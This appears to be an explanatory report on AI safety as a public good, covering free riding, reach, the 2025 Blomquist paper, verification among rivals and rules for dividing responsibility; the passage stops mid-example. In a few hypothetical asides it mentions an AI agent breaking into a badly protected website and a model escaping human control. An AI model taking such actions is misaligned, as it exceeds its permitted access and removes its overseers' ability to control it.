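# AI safety as a regional, national and global public good, and who is responsible for it at each level

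## What a public good is, and how far its benefits reach

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others, and that nobody can stop people within its range from using. A street light, for example, lights the way for everyone who walks past, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists use the concept to explain why markets supply too little of certain useful things, and many see that shortfall as a reason for governments to step in. Some scientists and officials now describe the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) as a good that the whole world shares.

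### Two tests and four kinds of good

The definition combines two tests, and economists arrived at them separately. The American economist Paul Samuelson supplied one of them in 1954, in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", a paper that took up just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, points out. Samuelson described goods that people consume together, so that one person's enjoyment subtracts nothing from anyone else's. Economists now call this property non-rivalry. It has a simple algebraic form. If X is the total amount of a good and x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts that each person consumes, then for an ordinary good such as rice

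X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

because every grain goes to one eater only. For one of Samuelson's collective goods

X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ

because everybody consumes the whole of it. A year later Samuelson wrote that the theory went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian authors of the previous 75 years. His examples in that follow-up, which Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* reproduces, were national defence and an outdoor circus.

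The circus shows why non-rivalry is not enough. Put a fence around the field and the owner can sell tickets, although one more spectator still takes nothing from the rest. The missing test is non-excludability: nobody can keep people from benefiting, or only at an unreasonable cost. Textbooks tend to credit Samuelson with the whole definition, but Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the pairing of the two tests to Richard Musgrave, a German-born economist who worked in the United States. Musgrave published the two-part definition in 1969. Four years later he and Peggy Musgrave drew up the two-by-two table that most students now meet first. With everyday examples, it looks like this:

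| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves just as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can shut people out** | Private good: a bag of rice | Club good: a film at the cinema |
| **Nobody can shut people out** | Common good: fish in the sea | Public good: a street light |

Technology and law can change whether people can be excluded from a good. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of radio. Anyone with a receiver could once tune in, but digital technology allows a broadcaster to lock out listeners who have not paid. Similarly, once an inventor has published an idea, others can copy it freely unless a patent gives the inventor the right to stop them.

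Non-excludability also has the drawback that nobody can opt out. Citizens want different amounts of national defence, and neighbours will tolerate different amounts of smoke, but they all live with the same level. Whoever decides how much of a public good to provide therefore decides for everyone within its range, including those who would have chosen differently.

### Free riding

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why a market fails to supply such goods. Two neighbours, Bob and Sally, would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150 to set up. Together they value it at 200, so both could gain from having it. If they split the bill, each pays 75 for something worth 100 and ends up 25 ahead. If Bob pays the whole bill, he ends up 50 worse off, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. If neither pays, there is no station and neither gains or loses anything.

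If Sally pays, Bob gains 25 by paying and 100 by keeping his money. If she refuses, he loses 50 by paying and nothing by keeping his money. Whatever Sally does, Bob is better off not paying, and Sally faces the same payoffs. So neither pays and the station never opens, although both would prefer sharing the cost to having no station. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

The example also shows that sharing a good changes the test for whether it is worth having. The rice is worth buying if the one person who eats it values it at more than its price. The radio station is worth its cost if the valuations of all its listeners add up to more than that cost, even if no single listener would pay for it alone.

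Bob would at least notice Sally's refusal, but in a large group even that restraint disappears. When thousands of people pay for a service, one who pays a little less makes no visible difference to it and provokes no reprisal. If they all reason this way, the service shrinks. Musgrave made this argument in a 1939 footnote, which Desmarais-Tremblay identifies as its earliest clear statement in English. In 1964 James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance for someone who enjoys a public good while leaving its cost to others. Mancur Olson extended the argument the next year from taxes to all collective action.

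Musgrave assumed selfish contributors for the sake of argument, but he thought pure egoism was as unrealistic as pure altruism. Later experiments have also challenged the standard analysis to some extent. It is therefore safer to conclude that voluntary payment will produce too little of a public good than that it will produce none.

The classic remedy is to make people pay. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses out of self-interest, since ships cannot be charged each time they use the light, and that the state should fund them through a compulsory levy. A levy prevents people from opting out of payment, but the government still doesn't know how much of the good they want, and they have a reason to understate that when their tax depends on the answer. A levy also requires an authority that can tax all or at least most of those who benefit. Such an authority exists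 for a lighthouse or an army.

### Reach

A good's reach is how far its benefits extend. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021), a survey of the field, lists reach, under the name "spillover range", as one of four properties that affect the prospects of supplying a good. The other three are non-rivalry, non-excludability, and how separate contributions combine into a total.

A street light benefits one street, and national defence covers everyone inside a country's borders. Clean water in a river that flows through several countries benefits a region, and a stable climate benefits all of humanity. In this report, "regional" refers to a group of countries, such as the members of the European Union or of ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations). Parts of a single country are called states or provinces instead. These levels are used for convenience. Morrissey's *Defining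 International Public Goods* describes reach as a spectrum from local to global, with no clear divisions between the points along it.

The benefits of a public good seldom stop at a border. Charles Tiebout's *Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization* gives the example of a community that sprays against mosquitoes, which means fewer bites for people in a neighbouring community that does not spray. A benefit that falls outside the jurisdiction that caused it is a spillover. Harm can also spill over, as when a factory pollutes a river that another country drinks from. Councillors in the town that sprays answer to their own voters, so they have little reason to consider the benefit to the neighbours when they set the budget. They will probably spray less than the two towns together would want.

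Governments can therefore end up in the position of Bob and Sally. If two countries lie on opposite banks of a river, and a clean-up would cost 150 and be worth 100 to each of them, the sums are the same as for the radio station, and each country is tempted to let the other pay. Bob and Sally's government can tax them both, but two sovereign countries have no common authority above them unless they have created one, as the members of the European Union have for some purposes. Without one, they have to reach an agreement and then keep to it.

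The reach of a public good affects how hard it is to supply, but the difficulty may not rise steadily as reach grows. Sandler (2006), in *Regional public goods and international organizations*, argues that goods that benefit a group of countries face many obstacles that neither national nor global goods face.

### Reach, provider and authority

Arguments about public goods often fail to distinguish how far a good reaches, who provides it, and who has authority over it. The same four examples show how these can differ from one another.

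| Good | Whom it benefits | Who does the work | Who can decide or compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street light | People on the street | An electrician, paid by the town or by a resident | The town council |
| National defence | Everyone in the country | Armed forces and arms manufacturers | The national government |
| Clean shared river | People in every country along it | Farms, factories and sewage works on its banks | Each government for its own stretch, or a joint body if they have set one up |
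| Stable climate | Everyone | Power companies, manufacturers, farmers and drivers in every country | National governments, bound in part by treaties |

In economics, "public" describes who can benefit from a good and has little to do with whether a public body supplies it, though the two are often confused. A street light is a public good even if one resident pays for it. National defence is also a public good, though private firms build much of what an army uses.

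It is also a mistake to assume that authority over a good that benefits the whole world must lie with a world body. A stable climate benefits everyone, but national governments license the power stations that affect it. Some economists do think that authority *ought* to follow reach as closely as possible. Olson (1969) named this idea in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*. According to *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures*, it requires the area in which people benefit from a programme to match the borders of the government that runs and finances it. This is a rule for designing governments, not a description of existing ones, and no government is large enough to match a good with global reach.

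### AI safety and the 2025 paper

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as the measures and mechanisms that aim to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. The definition covers present harms, such as biased decisions and privacy violations, as well as longer-term risks to human agency and the stability of societies.

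Their economic argument is similar to the one for the radio station. The company that adopts a safety measure bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people it can't charge. For example, a developer that delays a new model for another month of tests loses a month of sales, and the tests may protect many people who will never be its customers. The developer also benefits when its competitors are careful, even if it is not. Blomquist and colleagues see the same temptation to rely on others' efforts among research institutions and countries, and expect total investment in safety to fall short of what would be best for everyone. They distinguish between technical measures, knowledge and institutions, and do not claim that all of AI safety is a public good, noting that owners can withhold some of the tools involved.

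Sixteen people wrote the paper, which appeared on 11 March 2025. The two lead authors, Kayla Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, belong to the Oxford China Policy Lab and to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Their co-authors include staff of Concordia AI (a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (an American think tank), and academics from Cambridge, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. China and the United States are rivals in AI, so a group with members from institutions in both countries had some reason to be cautious.

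The paper is cautious, offering a research agenda rather than policy recommendations. According to a note beside the author list, authorship does not imply agreement with every point because there are so many authors. Carnegie, which lists Blomquist and colleagues among its publications, says it takes no institutional positions on public policy. A claim in the paper is therefore best taken as an argument the group thought worth examining, not as the settled view of any one author or employer.

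Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that a good can be public within a community, a city, a country or a region. They concentrate on the global level because they expect AI to affect the whole world and to create coordination problems on the same scale. They give the other levels less than two pages out of some forty. There they suggest that safety work might begin at national and regional level, partly because responsibility can become diluted when people treat an issue as global from the start. Their research agenda leaves much of the matter open, including how far safety standards can work as a national public good and how far they need global coordination to be effective. It also leaves open how to give all the countries affected by AI models a say when capability and responsibility are concentrated in the few companies that build the most capable ones.

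Calling an unsafe AI model a global problem instead of a national one doesn't change which companies build it or which governments could regulate them, so it may not change who must solve the problem.

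## Which parts of AI safety are public goods, and for whom

"AI safety" can mean a low risk of harm from AI, or the work that keeps the risk low. Blomquist and colleagues define it as the work, but they mostly have the low risk in mind when they argue that it is a public good. Tests, standards, knowledge, staff and computing power are means of achieving low risk, which can be a public good even if many of those means are not.

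### A public outcome from private means

Street lighting works the same way. The light is a public good, but the bulb and the electrician's working hours are private goods. The bulb can only light one street at a time, and the shop only gives it to someone who pays.

Suppose a company's testers discover that a new model would help someone make a dangerous virus, and the company fixes this before release. Everyone the virus might have reached is now safer, and the company couldn't limit this protection to its customers. But the time and computing power the testers used on this model weren't available for other models, and the company decided who could use them. Blomquist and colleagues describe computing infrastructure, research funding and specialist staff as both rivalrous (one party's use leaves less for others) and excludable (the owner can keep others out).

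There are two arguments that nobody can keep others from benefiting from AI safety. The first is that harm from AI crosses borders, so a measure that prevents harm in one country also protects people elsewhere. The second is that knowledge spreads. A patent may hold a finding back for a time, but AI safety researchers have usually posted their papers and code publicly, and good ideas end up in use across the field. The first argument is stronger, because the second depends on a habit of openness that companies and governments can abandon.

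Neither reason covers everything the paper includes under AI safety, such as protection from biased decisions and privacy violations. A hospital that pays for a more accurate diagnostic model protects its own patients, and the seller can refuse to supply a hospital that doesn't pay. The market may provide this kind of safety reasonably well, as long as hospitals can tell a good model from a bad one, but it is more likely to neglect people who have no part in the sale.

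How widely an AI safety measure protects people depends on the harm it prevents. If faulty AI software shuts down a power grid, most of the victims live in the countries that the grid serves. If a model gives dangerous medical advice only in Thai, it mainly endangers Thai speakers. A model that escaped human control could endanger people everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues list failures in AI-dependent infrastructure among the "borderless" risks that all humanity faces, but many such failures would affect only one country or region.

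### The three layers

Blomquist and colleagues divide the public goods connected with advanced AI into three layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable AI systems, open-source testing tools and safety protocols. Unlike clean air, these exist only if people build and maintain them. The knowledge layer consists of scientific understanding of AI and know-how about governing it. This knowledge becomes more valuable as more people contribute, but a few institutions and regions hold most of the expertise needed to apply it. The institutional layer consists of rules, good practices and procedures for responding to incidents. A regulator can copy another country's procedure without depriving that country of anything, but the trained staff needed to carry it out are scarce.

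The layers show where shortages may arise, but they don't separate the outcome from the means of achieving it. The technical layer, for example, includes both reliable AI systems, which are part of the outcome, and testing tools, which are a means. The paper also leaves open whether knowledge is a public good in its own right or a tool for making AI safe. The answer affects what researchers should publish, because if knowledge is only a tool, publishing a finding is worthwhile only when that makes AI safer, whereas any published finding provides the good if knowledge is the good itself. Some findings also help people build dangerous systems.

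### Four documents from 2024

Between July and September 2024, four groups of experts published documents that connect AI with global public goods. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the public good is safety protocols and verification in a statement from Venice, scientific understanding in the Manhattan Declaration, the capacity to govern AI in a report from Shanghai, and several of these in a United Nations (UN) report. The wording of the Venice statement and the Manhattan Declaration does not quite fit this description.

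The Venice statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urged states to recognise that AI safety as a whole is a public good, because loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. That reason concerns how widely the harm could spread, and the statement does not discuss rivalry or excludability.

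In the statement, the scientists presented protocols and verification as means of achieving safety. They proposed agreements on emergency preparedness, independent research into safety and verification, and a rule that developers must make a "safety case" before they deploy a model whose capabilities exceed a set threshold. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Developers would present it to their own country's authorities, and an international body would coordinate these national authorities. The scientists therefore wanted national governments to do much of the work of providing a global good.

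They also wanted governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for independent research, but published versions of the IDAIS statement differ on how much. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's piece in the magazine *Noema*, reproduces a version with an eventual target of a third of AI research and development. Another copy gives the amount only as "a significant fraction".

On 22 September, two weeks after the Venice statement, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) after a meeting at UN headquarters, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The title and the signatories' commitments to international research and open science support the view that scientific understanding was their main concern. But they apply the phrase "global public good" to AI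 itself, in the heading of the third of their ten points.

AI itself meets neither condition for a public good. A model's owner can charge for it or refuse to serve a whole country, and a chip processing one person's request has less capacity for others. Blomquist and colleagues point to American moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology as a sign that governments can exclude others too. The declaration's signatories probably meant "public good" in its everyday sense of something that benefits the public, since under the same heading they commit to AI that respects human rights and helps improve health and education. Bengio co-sponsored the declaration just after taking part in the Venice meeting, so he supported two uses of the phrase within a month.

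"AI Safety as Global Public Goods" is a report that appeared in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Blomquist and colleagues describe it as a broad policy document that covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, and that treats the capacity to govern AI as a shared resource. Part of that capacity is a public good. Regulators who teach another country's regulators how to investigate an accident still have that knowledge themselves. Investigators' time is not a public good, because they can't work on two accidents at once.

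The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is the work of an advisory body of experts who served in a personal capacity. It represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Blomquist and colleagues quote a passage in which the public good is scientific knowledge that countries pool, but they find that the report as a whole also treats standards, institutional capacity and infrastructure as public goods. The report's recommendations include an international scientific panel and a global fund for AI. The panel's published findings would be non-rivalrous and non-excludable. Money from the fund would be rivalrous and excludable, because a million dollars spent on computers in one country can't be spent in another.

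### How the phrase has developed since

In 2025 prominent speakers continued to apply the phrase "public good" to AI itself. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports Bengio's argument that the world must manage advanced AI as a global public good and not leave it solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference records that in July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, called for AI to be an international public good and promised support for capacity building in developing countries. IDAIS also met in Shanghai that month to discuss misalignment, the risk that AI systems will pursue goals that people did not intend, according to its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

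Li's call and the Venice statement can lead to different policies. If AI is the public good, governments should help more people obtain it, but if safety is, they may sometimes have to keep a dangerous model from spreading. The conflict is sharpest over open-source AI, in which developers publish models, code or data for others to use and adapt.

In *Open-Source AI*, Jia, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the 2024 Shanghai report, argue that open-source AI from China adds to the supply of global public goods. They still treat AI safety as a public good and call for better safety governance of open models. Xue Lan, who had taken part in the Venice meeting, was one of their advisers.

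Jia and colleagues support their case for cooperation with an idea from game theory. In the usual analysis, each player takes the other's choice as given and chooses the best reply, which is why Bob and Sally never got their radio station. Jia and colleagues want people to move to a "Kantian" equilibrium, which they explain through the maxim that you should not do to others what you would not want done to yourself. Bob would then compare a world in which both neighbours pay with one in which neither does, and he would choose to pay. But the payoffs have not changed, and Sally would still do better by letting him pay alone. The argument works only if most participants reason this way or trust one another to do so.

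Their survey suggests that even supporters of open-source AI have doubts about safety. It drew 1,136 valid responses in July 2025, mainly through ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. About 61 per cent of respondents thought that openness sometimes or greatly improved safety, compared with more than 70 per cent for each of the other five benefits listed. When asked why people chose closed models, 43 per cent mentioned better control of security risks, while 32 per cent gave that reason for choosing open ones. The respondents were volunteers from the open-source community, so a broader sample might well be more sceptical.

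### Six examples

The two tests and the idea of reach give clearer answers for particular items than for "AI safety" as a whole.

| Item | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone shut others out? | Reach | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published interpretability method (a way of finding out what happens inside a model) | No. Any number of laboratories can apply it | No, once it is public | Global | Public good |
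| An unpublished evaluation of a model | No. A second reader takes nothing from the first | Yes. The developer decides who reads it | The developer and anyone it trusts | Club good |
| A trained evaluator's time | Yes. An hour on one model is lost to others | Yes. The employer assigns the work | Whoever employs the evaluator | Private good |
| A shared register of AI incidents | Usually not, but attackers may exploit what they read | It depends on the rules of access | Members only, or everyone | Resists classification |
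| A national rule on chatbots for children | No. One child's protection doesn't reduce another's | Not within the country | National, with possible spillovers | National public good |
| A low risk of losing control of a model | No. Everyone enjoys the same low risk | No | Global | Global public good |

A published interpretability method is a public good, free to all, but outside researchers can't always use it on the models they want to study. They may need access to a model's internal workings, which many companies keep private.

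A developer can withhold the report of an evaluation of its model. If its engineers use the report to correct a dangerous fault, people who never read it are still safer. But other developers may have the same fault in their models and, without the report, may not find it until it causes harm.

The rule on chatbots can also protect children in other countries, if a company finds it cheaper to change its product everywhere than to run two versions. Or the company may check where each user lives and change nothing abroad. The rule also needs inspectors, whose time is as limited as evaluators' time. If the number of chatbots grows much faster than the number of inspectors, each child will be less protected.

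The incident register doesn't fit a single category. An entry that explains how someone tricked a model into revealing dangerous information helps other developers fix the weakness, but it could also help attackers find it. The entry is less useful to everyone else if an attacker reads it first. The register's managers could admit only vetted developers, which would make it a club good, but then a hospital that relies on the same model might miss the warning. They could instead publish a short alert as a public good and restrict the details to members as a club good. In the Venice statement, IDAIS proposed central databases of AI incidents but did not specify who could read them.

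### Safety work that also raises capability

A government might keep a safety technique secret because it would also help a rival to build more powerful AI. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety measures work only if the developer already has advanced AI, and some research into safety teaches developers how to make their systems more capable. They distinguish work that is clearly separable from capability from work that is closely tied to it:

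| Separable from capability | Tied to capability |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content or discriminatory patterns | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
| Protocols and frameworks for testing safety | Evaluations that require sophisticated reasoning by AI |
| Incident procedures and documentation standards | Improvements in reliability that also raise performance |
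| Tools for auditing and explaining what AI does | Scalable oversight: ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle to check |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Evaluation appears on both sides of the table. A rival would learn little about building better models from a checklist for testing whether a shutdown switch works, while an automated evaluator that can follow a complex scientific argument might have many other uses. Interpretability is also hard to place. The paper uses it as an example of research that may enable riskier applications, but later lists interpretability tools among the work that developers can credibly separate from capability. Governments would therefore need to consider individual projects, because projects in the same field can differ in how safe they are to share.

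The connection also makes it possible to present ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety, a practice called "safetywashing". In a 2024 paper of that name, Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with measures of their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose closely in line with capability, so a company could do well on those benchmarks simply by building a more powerful model.

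This evidence comes from models from 2024 and earlier, and a correlation doesn't prove that the safety gains were false, since a more capable model may really make fewer mistakes. But if a model improves on a test whenever it becomes more capable, companies already have a commercial reason to raise the score. Public money for safety research would do more good where the market doesn't reward progress.

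### What secrecy costs

An invented example shows what happens when a developer keeps a safety method to itself. Two developers in rival countries each run a 2 per cent risk per year of causing an accident that would harm the whole world, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 4%

The first developer then discovers a method that halves the risk. If it uses the method but keeps it secret, the chance is

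1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

If both developers use the method, the chance is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

Even when kept secret, the method benefits everyone, because it makes an accident at the first developer less likely. But secrecy also leaves everyone, including people in the country that keeps the secret, with an extra risk of about one percentage point. Publication would have made the method a global public good. If the developer shares it with a few trusted partners, it is a club good. If the government passes it to every developer at home and to none abroad, it is available nationally but is still a club good.

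Sharing a safety method can sometimes increase risk. If the method also made the second developer's models more powerful, and this raised the risk they pose by more than one percentage point, keeping it secret would be safer. A government may refuse to share it even when the added risk is smaller, because it sees any gain in a rival's military or economic strength as a loss. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state may fear a competitor's AI more than it fears accidents.

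### What rivals can share

In the Venice statement, IDAIS called on states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. States can do this more easily for the separable work in the table than for alignment research. The scientists also wanted research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers, and perhaps by other states. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

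Verification suits rivals because the party checking a claim doesn't need to learn how to build the system. For instance, an auditor could confirm to a foreign government that a company had tested a model and corrected its faults, without giving that government the model. But researchers are still working on the necessary methods, and the scientists wanted international teams to develop them and look for weaknesses, so that all sides would trust them.

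They found it somewhat encouraging that states that distrusted one another had used verification to support past agreements. Gardels compares their meetings to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and influenced several treaties on nuclear weapons. Pugwash shows that scientists from rival states can help make an agreement possible. It is less useful for judging whether verification will work for AI, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from a great distance but may have no way of noticing a change to a model's software.

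More recent initiatives have concentrated on measurement, testing and good practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) begins with risk assessment, including audits, secure evaluation facilities and metrology, the science of measurement. Much of this resembles the separable work in the table. The next part covers building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, which is closer to capabilities work. Countries can therefore agree on a research priority that includes work they would be reluctant to share.

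Singapore has also organised joint tests. According to *Strengthening global AI safety*, experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam took part in a regional challenge to find out how advanced models handle local languages and values, which also involved China, India, Japan and South Korea. Participants "red-teamed" the models, meaning they tried to make them misbehave to find their faults. The results matter most to people in the region and reveal little about how to build a model. Governments may be much less willing to share tests of whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

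The declaration of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi mentions a "Trusted AI Commons", which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative AI development* describes as a voluntary platform for technical resources and good practices. Because participation is voluntary, members can contribute what they lose little by sharing and keep the rest. For more sensitive findings, Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, in which developers share the main principles of a method but protect the technical details. For example, a developer might warn a competitor about a type of fault without explaining how to exploit it.

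### Is AI a global commons?

Some scholars prefer to call AI a global commons. They want governments to address its social, environmental and safety risks together, along with what they see as the causes of those risks, such as the pursuit of monopoly power. Others use "commons" to mean resources that a community manages for itself, including shared data, public computing facilities and openly available models.

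The danger with a common good in the economist's sense, such as fish that anyone can catch, is that people will take too much, whereas with a public good, such as a street light, they may provide too little. The usual remedy for overfishing is to limit the catch, but a street light needs someone to pay for it.

People in Norway can benefit from a low risk of losing control of AI without reducing the benefit to people in Peru. But taking risks can resemble fishing, where each catch leaves less for others. Suppose governments agreed to tolerate no more than a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident per year. With their original methods, the two developers in the earlier example would use up the whole allowance, and a third could start only if the first two reduced their risk. Similarly, a stable climate is a public good, but the atmosphere can absorb only so much greenhouse gas before the climate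 changes, so each country's emissions leave less room for everyone else's.

For AI, this comparison depends on an agreed limit on total risk and on reliable measurements of how much risk each developer adds. Governments have neither. If they had both, they could divide the permitted risk among developers, much as they divide a permitted catch among fishing fleets.

The commons view is already useful for some of the resources used in safety work. If several countries' safety institutes share a computing facility, they have to decide who uses it first and for how long, even after they have paid for it. But calling today's most capable AI models commons in the economist's sense is misleading, since their owners can generally decide who may use them. People who want AI to become a commons are proposing a change in ownership and control, and they have to defend that proposal on its merits.

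Writers on AI often use the labels "public good" and "commons" loosely. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, would offer good practices that any number of people can copy, so these would be public goods if access is open. One copy of the Shanghai report on "global public goods" has the file name "AI Governance as Global Public Commons".

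## What "responsible" can mean, and rules for dividing responsibility

Knowing who benefits from AI safety doesn't settle who should do the work. People usually answer that second question by calling someone responsible, but politicians, lawyers and engineers mean different things by the word. As a result, people arguing about who is responsible for an AI accident are often arguing about different questions.

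### Four senses of the word

Suppose a chemical plant leaks into a river that supplies drinking water to the next country. The plant caused the harm. The national inspectorate had the duty to check the pipes and the power to close the site. An insurer pays for the tankers that bring clean water to the towns downstream. A minister has to explain to parliament why nobody had inspected the plant for three years. People in those towns could correctly call any of the four responsible.

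Causing harm concerns the past and doesn't require fault, since even a well-maintained pipe can burst. The duty to act mostly concerns the future and requires the power to act, because an inspectorate can't make a site safe if it isn't allowed to enter. A contract or a law can shift the obligation to pay to someone who had nothing to do with the leak. Having to answer means owing an explanation of what happened to someone who is entitled to ask for it and can act if it is inadequate.

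The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his job, responsible for the wreck because he caused it, and responsible in court, where he faced both punishment and claims for damages. Hart grouped punishment, compensation and blame as liability. For public goods, separating who pays from who is held accountable is more useful, because they are often different parties. The captain was responsible in all of Hart's senses, but after an AI accident those responsibilities may be spread over a company, two governments and an insurer.

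### Rules for assigning responsibility

One common rule assigns responsibility to whoever contributed most to the risk. Environmental lawyers call a version of it the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1972. The best argument for the rule is that it gives those who create a risk an incentive to reduce it. A company that expects to pay 5 million for a leak will spend 1 million on a pipe that prevents it, but may keep the old pipe if it expects taxpayers to pay.

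But contributions can't always be separated. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks into a badly protected website. The developer could have prevented all of the harm by restraining the agent, and the website's owner could have prevented all of it by repairing the website. Their contributions therefore add up to 200 per cent, and arithmetic alone can't divide the cost between them.

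A contributor may also be unable to pay. In 2024, a cyberattack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed the data of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, a form of insolvency (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Whatever part weak security played in the attack, the company could not have compensated everyone affected.

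The capacity rule gives responsibility to whoever is most able to act. A strong swimmer who sees a child drowning should jump in, even if she didn't push the child in. The rule suits emergencies, when there is no time to investigate the cause. It also suits AI development, because a developer can watch what its agents do during training and outsiders usually can't. But ability is partly a choice. If one developer builds a good monitoring system and its competitor doesn't bother, the rule gives the first more work and the second an excuse to do less.

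Responsibility could instead go to whoever benefits, which may mean those who benefit from the risky activity or from making it safe. Oil shipping illustrates the first reading. When a tanker spill costs more than the shipowner's liability covers, an international fund can pay compensation with money from companies that receive oil by sea. These companies depend on tankers for their trade, although they didn't spill the oil.

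*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related idea, the Windfall Clause. AI companies would commit to donate all profits above a certain level, such as one per cent of world economic output. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think people are more likely to accept and honour such commitments if they make them before the profits arrive. The clause also ties payment to benefit, though it is meant to spread the gains from AI rather than to compensate victims.

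On the other reading, potential victims pay for their own protection. This happened on the Rhine, where potash mines in the French region of Alsace discharged salt that harmed water users downstream. Under a 1976 convention, the Netherlands agreed to pay 34 per cent of the cost of reducing the discharge, France and West Germany 30 per cent each, and Switzerland 6 per cent. Paying the polluter can be better for the victim than enduring the pollution. As a general rule, though, it would reward anyone who creates a danger and waits to be paid to reduce it.

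The jurisdiction rule assigns responsibility to whoever has legal authority over the activity. Inspections, fines and bans require that authority, and under this rule the public knows whom to complain to. The rule can fail in shipping, where an owner can register a vessel in a country with lax rules. That country then has authority over the ship but little reason to be strict, since few of the people at risk live there. Blomquist and colleagues warn of a similar "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with less burdensome rules. Jurisdictions can also overlap. If a company in one country runs an agent that damages a computer in another, both governments may claim authority.

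The rules conflict less if each is applied to the kind of responsibility it suits. Whoever is best placed to stop a harm can act at once and later recover the cost from whoever caused it. A government with jurisdiction over neither party may still be able to demand an explanation.

### Matching authority to reach

The jurisdiction rule takes existing borders as given, but economists and lawyers have also asked where authority should lie. One answer is Olson's principle of fiscal equivalence, under which a government's borders should match the area that its services affect. By that standard, the government of the town that sprays too little against mosquitoes covers too small an area.

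A government can also be too large. Suppose a country of 100 citizens could build a flood barrier for 100, funded by a national tax of 1 each. The barrier would protect only 40 citizens but be worth 5 to each of them, or 200 in total, twice its cost. The other 60 would pay 1 each and get nothing, and they could outvote the 40. A local government covering only the 40 could charge them 2.50 each and build the barrier. For the same reason, a world body might neglect a model that gives dangerous medical advice only in Thai.

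Wallace Oates, another American economist, gave a more precise result, the decentralization theorem, in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If local provision costs no more than central provision and has no spillovers, local governments that each provide what their own residents want are at least as efficient as a central government that provides the same amount everywhere. Under these conditions, local provision is more efficient when people in different places want different amounts.

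For example, suppose the people of North want 10 inspections of chatbots a month and the people of South want 2. Let each region's loss be the square of the gap between what it wants and what it gets. If the central government carries out 6 inspections in each, the total loss is

(10 − 6)² + (2 − 6)² = 16 + 16 = 32

If each region decides for itself, the loss is zero. But a single inspectorate might need only one laboratory instead of two, and if that saved more than 32 in the same units, central provision would be better despite the mismatch.

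The theorem therefore supports local decisions on some kinds of AI safety but gives little support for them on others. Countries can reasonably set different rules for how chatbots speak to children, but they can't choose different levels of risk from a model that escapes human control, since everyone is exposed to the same risk. Tests of the most capable models fall in between, because governments may differ on what to test for, but each would need the same scarce experts and expensive computers.

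A related principle, subsidiarity, is in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. In areas outside its exclusive powers, the Union may act only if its member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Anyone who wants to move a decision up to the Union therefore has to justify the move. If enough national parliaments object that a draft law breaches the principle, the Commission must review the draft. Olson's principle doesn't favor the lower level, because he considers a government that is too large as much a mistake as one that is too small.

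Even a perfect match between authority and reach leaves the bill to be divided. Olson's principle identifies the group that should pay, which is everyone who benefits, but not how its members should share the cost. Imagine a world authority with power over every AI developer, so that its borders match the reach of a low risk of losing control. It needs 100 million a year for inspections, and the world has three countries:

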